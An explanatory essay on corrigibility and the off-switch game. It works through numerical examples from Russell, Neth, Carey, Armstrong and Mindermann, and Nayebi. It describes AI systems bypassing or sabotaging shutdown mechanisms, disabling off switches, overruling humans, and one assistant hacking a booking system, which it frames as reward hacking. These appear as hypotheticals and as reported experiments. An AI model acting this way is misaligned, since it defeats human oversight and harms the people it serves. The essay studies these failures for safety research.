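*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, and not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks and Alice judges correctly, she approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

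Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

But people make mistakes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Her mistakes turn down the good bookings and let through the bad ones, which make up 40% of the total and are worth −20 on average. Asking is then worth

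18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This is more than 10 only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%. If Alice errs more often than that, Rob gets a higher expected value by booking without asking.

Mistakes are probably rarer when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a model in which the person approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 20, Alice is wrong 27% of the time when the hotel is worth 20 or −20, but less than 5% of the time when it is worth 60. Overall, she is wrong about 24% of the time, and asking her is worth 13.7. If she were wrong equally often whatever the hotel was worth, with the same overall error rate, asking her would be worth only 11.7.

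If the robot's belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. A robot that is more uncertain gains more from waiting, while one that strongly expects the action to be good or bad loses more when the person wrongly overrules it.

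Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty about the utility matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

Asking also takes up people's time. If each question lowered Alice's utility by more than 8, Rob should book without asking even if she never made mistakes. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post, describes another problem that arises when the game has many rounds. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off.) If a person orders a shutdown in the first of 100 rounds, the system may prefer to stay on and do nothing, because it could propose something better in the next round. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut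 down" fixes this case. The post also notes that such systems usually pause or gather information rather than carry out the rejected plan, so these failures may be fairly mild.

### When the prior is wrong

How much the game protects against a wrong utility depends heavily on the robot's prior. The table gives the value of each option under four uniform priors. The first is Russell's, and the second is Neth's.

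| Rob's prior for the hotel's value | Booking at once | Asking a perfect judge | Asking is better if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 10 to 60 | 35 | 35 | never |

With the last prior, Rob is certain that Alice would like the hotel. It expects to gain nothing by asking, so any inconvenience or chance of a mistake in asking makes booking at once look better. If the hotel is really worth −20 to her, Rob still books it, and Alice loses 20 that a single question would have saved. Telling Rob afterwards wouldn't help, because its prior gives negative values a probability of zero, so it has to treat any complaint as a mistake.

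Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which the error is a programming mistake. In one, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the system contains a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty system is uncertain about θ but treats this formula as certain. It therefore values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and chooses it whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Even with the best choice in every other case, the average result is −1.05.

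Adding a shutdown button after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates an expected value of at least 2 for continuing and 0 for shutting down. If programmers force the system to obey the button, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown whenever the system takes the risky one. The game is then worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will bypass the button if it can find a way to.

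Carey also tries changing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes even a system that works correctly switch itself off. Another option is to give the system exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the system can reuse the button's parts.

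These examples rely on a large possible loss. If the risky action could lose only 20, the first game would be worth 0.45 on average despite the error. The examples still show that the theorem gives no protection here, because it assumes that the system's posterior is correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure, and recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

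Designers also cannot always detect the problem by checking whether the system predicts people's choices. If its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the system will predict perfectly that a person chooses that action, but it may then carry out the bad version.

### Does the system want to learn?

Neth's criticism applies even when the program contains no mistakes. The argument for deferring resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that use a set of probabilities instead of a single prior, sometimes do better by their own standards if they refuse free information. An agent may also have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly,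 because exact updating is too hard to compute in large problems.

Even an agent that always welcomes information may not defer. With the prior from −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her answer is worth 39.7, while booking at once is worth 40. Listening to Alice and then deciding is also worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. If she refused, Rob would see only about a 16% chance that she had made a mistake, but booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8, because a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5.

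Neth accepts that a system with a reasonable prior should sometimes overrule a person who makes mistakes, just as a car taking a toddler to school shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But designers made the system uncertain about the reward function because they couldn't specify the right one, and specifying the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard.

Alignment researchers often raise a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Asking is useful only while the answer could change what the system does. Suppose Rob has learned that the hotel is worth exactly 30 to Alice. Booking and asking are then equally good, and any chance of a wrong answer makes booking better. A powerful system might also disable its off switch first, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this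 possibility, which their game leaves out because the person's decision is its only source of information.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a system that has learned what people want would resist shutdown only when shutdown was bad for those people. In the usual example of the danger, the system considers three possible utility functions, none of which is the person's, so the fault is in the prior. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also blames the prior, and adds that the system's model of how people's actions depend on their values could also be wrong.

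This reply is correct, but it leaves designers with the problem they were trying to avoid. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, including the prior. Uncertainty can still help for a while, because a system with a lot left to learn has more reason to ask.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Researchers have begun to build systems on this principle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that the computation is feasible, but not that such a system would understand people's wishes in ordinary life.

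To infer a person's utility from behaviour, a system needs a model of how people choose. One simple model is the approval curve above, which makes a person more likely to choose an option the better it is. If someone chooses tea over coffee with probability p, the curve implies that

utility of tea − utility of coffee = β × ln(p/(1 − p))

The system can't infer β from the choices alone. If it assumes twice the true value, the differences between the inferred utilities double, but their ranking stays the same. Assuming a negative β would reverse the ranking and fit the choices equally well.

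*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Alice may refuse the hotel because she dislikes it and chooses well, or because she likes it and always chooses what is worst for her. Neither watching her for longer nor asking her would settle which is true, because both explanations predict everything she does, including her answers.

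A preference for simple explanations gets around the no-free-lunch theorems for prediction, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. One fitting pair has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This pair needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as possible, but it implies that the person never makes a mistake. Another pair of about the same length implies that the person has no preferences at all.

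Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of someone's values and biases would be longer. Even if a system found it, reversing both the planner and the reward function would give an account of similar length with the opposite values. Their argument is partly informal, because it too depends on the choice of programming language. They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

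Some errors in the model of human choice are harmless. For example, assuming the wrong positive value of β does no harm if only the ranking matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

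The approval curve shows how this can happen. With β = 1, someone who chooses tea over coffee 99.9% of the time has a utility difference of 6.9 between them, while someone who chooses tea 99.9999% of the time has one of 13.8. Their behaviour differs in fewer than one choice in a thousand. If the first person's rare choices of coffee are slips of the hand that the model doesn't account for, the system could underestimate the preference by half.

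In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved a more hopeful result. Under some plausible assumptions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated and human behaviour supported this. If these assumptions hold, better models of human psychology would steadily improve what systems infer. They too could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. Their proof is still compatible with the more pessimistic result, which allows for departures that their assumptions exclude.

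In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) separates errors that uncertainty can reduce from those it can't. Suppose people have rewarded answers with a few emojis. The data don't show whether they would like more, so a system that considers several possible reward functions has a reason to be careful, while one that settles on a single estimate may fill its answers with emojis. Dragan's group used the example of a robot that never encountered lava in training. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to lava being worth −100 and a 90% probability to its being worth 0, it should avoid a shortcut across lava that saves only 1.

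Systematically biased feedback, however, can teach a system the wrong utility even if it starts out uncertain. In another of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and approves. If the assistant assumes that users know what they are approving, each such approval makes it more confident that hacking is acceptable. Learning this wrong utility then leads to reward hacking.

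The person may also have no single utility for the system to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result about people who find some options incomparable. If a system forces them to choose, they may choose differently each time and so appear irrational. A system with too little doubt about its own estimate might then stop deferring to them. The researchers recommend letting people say they can't compare the options.

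### A few ranked objectives

An alternative is to make obedience an objective in its own right, so that it doesn't have to follow from uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first released in 2025, proposes five objectives in a fixed order:

1. wait for people's approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task

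The system adds up the five utilities with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. For example, suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.1. Weights of 313, 250, 202, 201 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the system acts without approval, it loses 2 × 313 = 626 on the first utility and can gain at most 404 + 201 + 20 = 625 through truthfulness, reversibility and the task.

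With these objectives, Rob would ask about the hotel whatever its prior over Alice's wishes. This is the right behavior in Carey's examples, but it can leave Alice worse off. If Alice is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth 7.6 to her and booking at once is worth 10, and Rob would still ask.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible system can still harm people on average. To show that the system he analyses benefits them, he assumes that a vigilant person switches it off whenever the available information implies that continuing is worse than stopping, and that switching it off is safe on average. The first assumption may fail if the person can't understand the system's plan, and the second may fail if the system controls a power grid.

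Developers would have to teach a real system these objectives, probably with some error. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11. But because the weights are so large, a 1% error in each safety objective could bring the total error to nearly 10. The limit on the probability would then be far above 1, so it would guarantee nothing. The theorem for tasks with many steps covers only systems that hardly look ahead, because its conditions imply that the system gives each step less than a ninth of the weight of the step before.

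Benavoli and colleagues also recommend ranking, with the shutdown instruction strictly above everything else. They acknowledge that such a ranking is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Current language models don't reliably follow one. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

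A system with ranked objectives doesn't need a correct prior over what people want, but it still needs correct beliefs about the world. In Nayebi's design, the system uses its own probabilities to work out whether an action would disable the off switch. If it is certain that a cable is unconnected to the switch, it will expect no penalty for cutting the cable.
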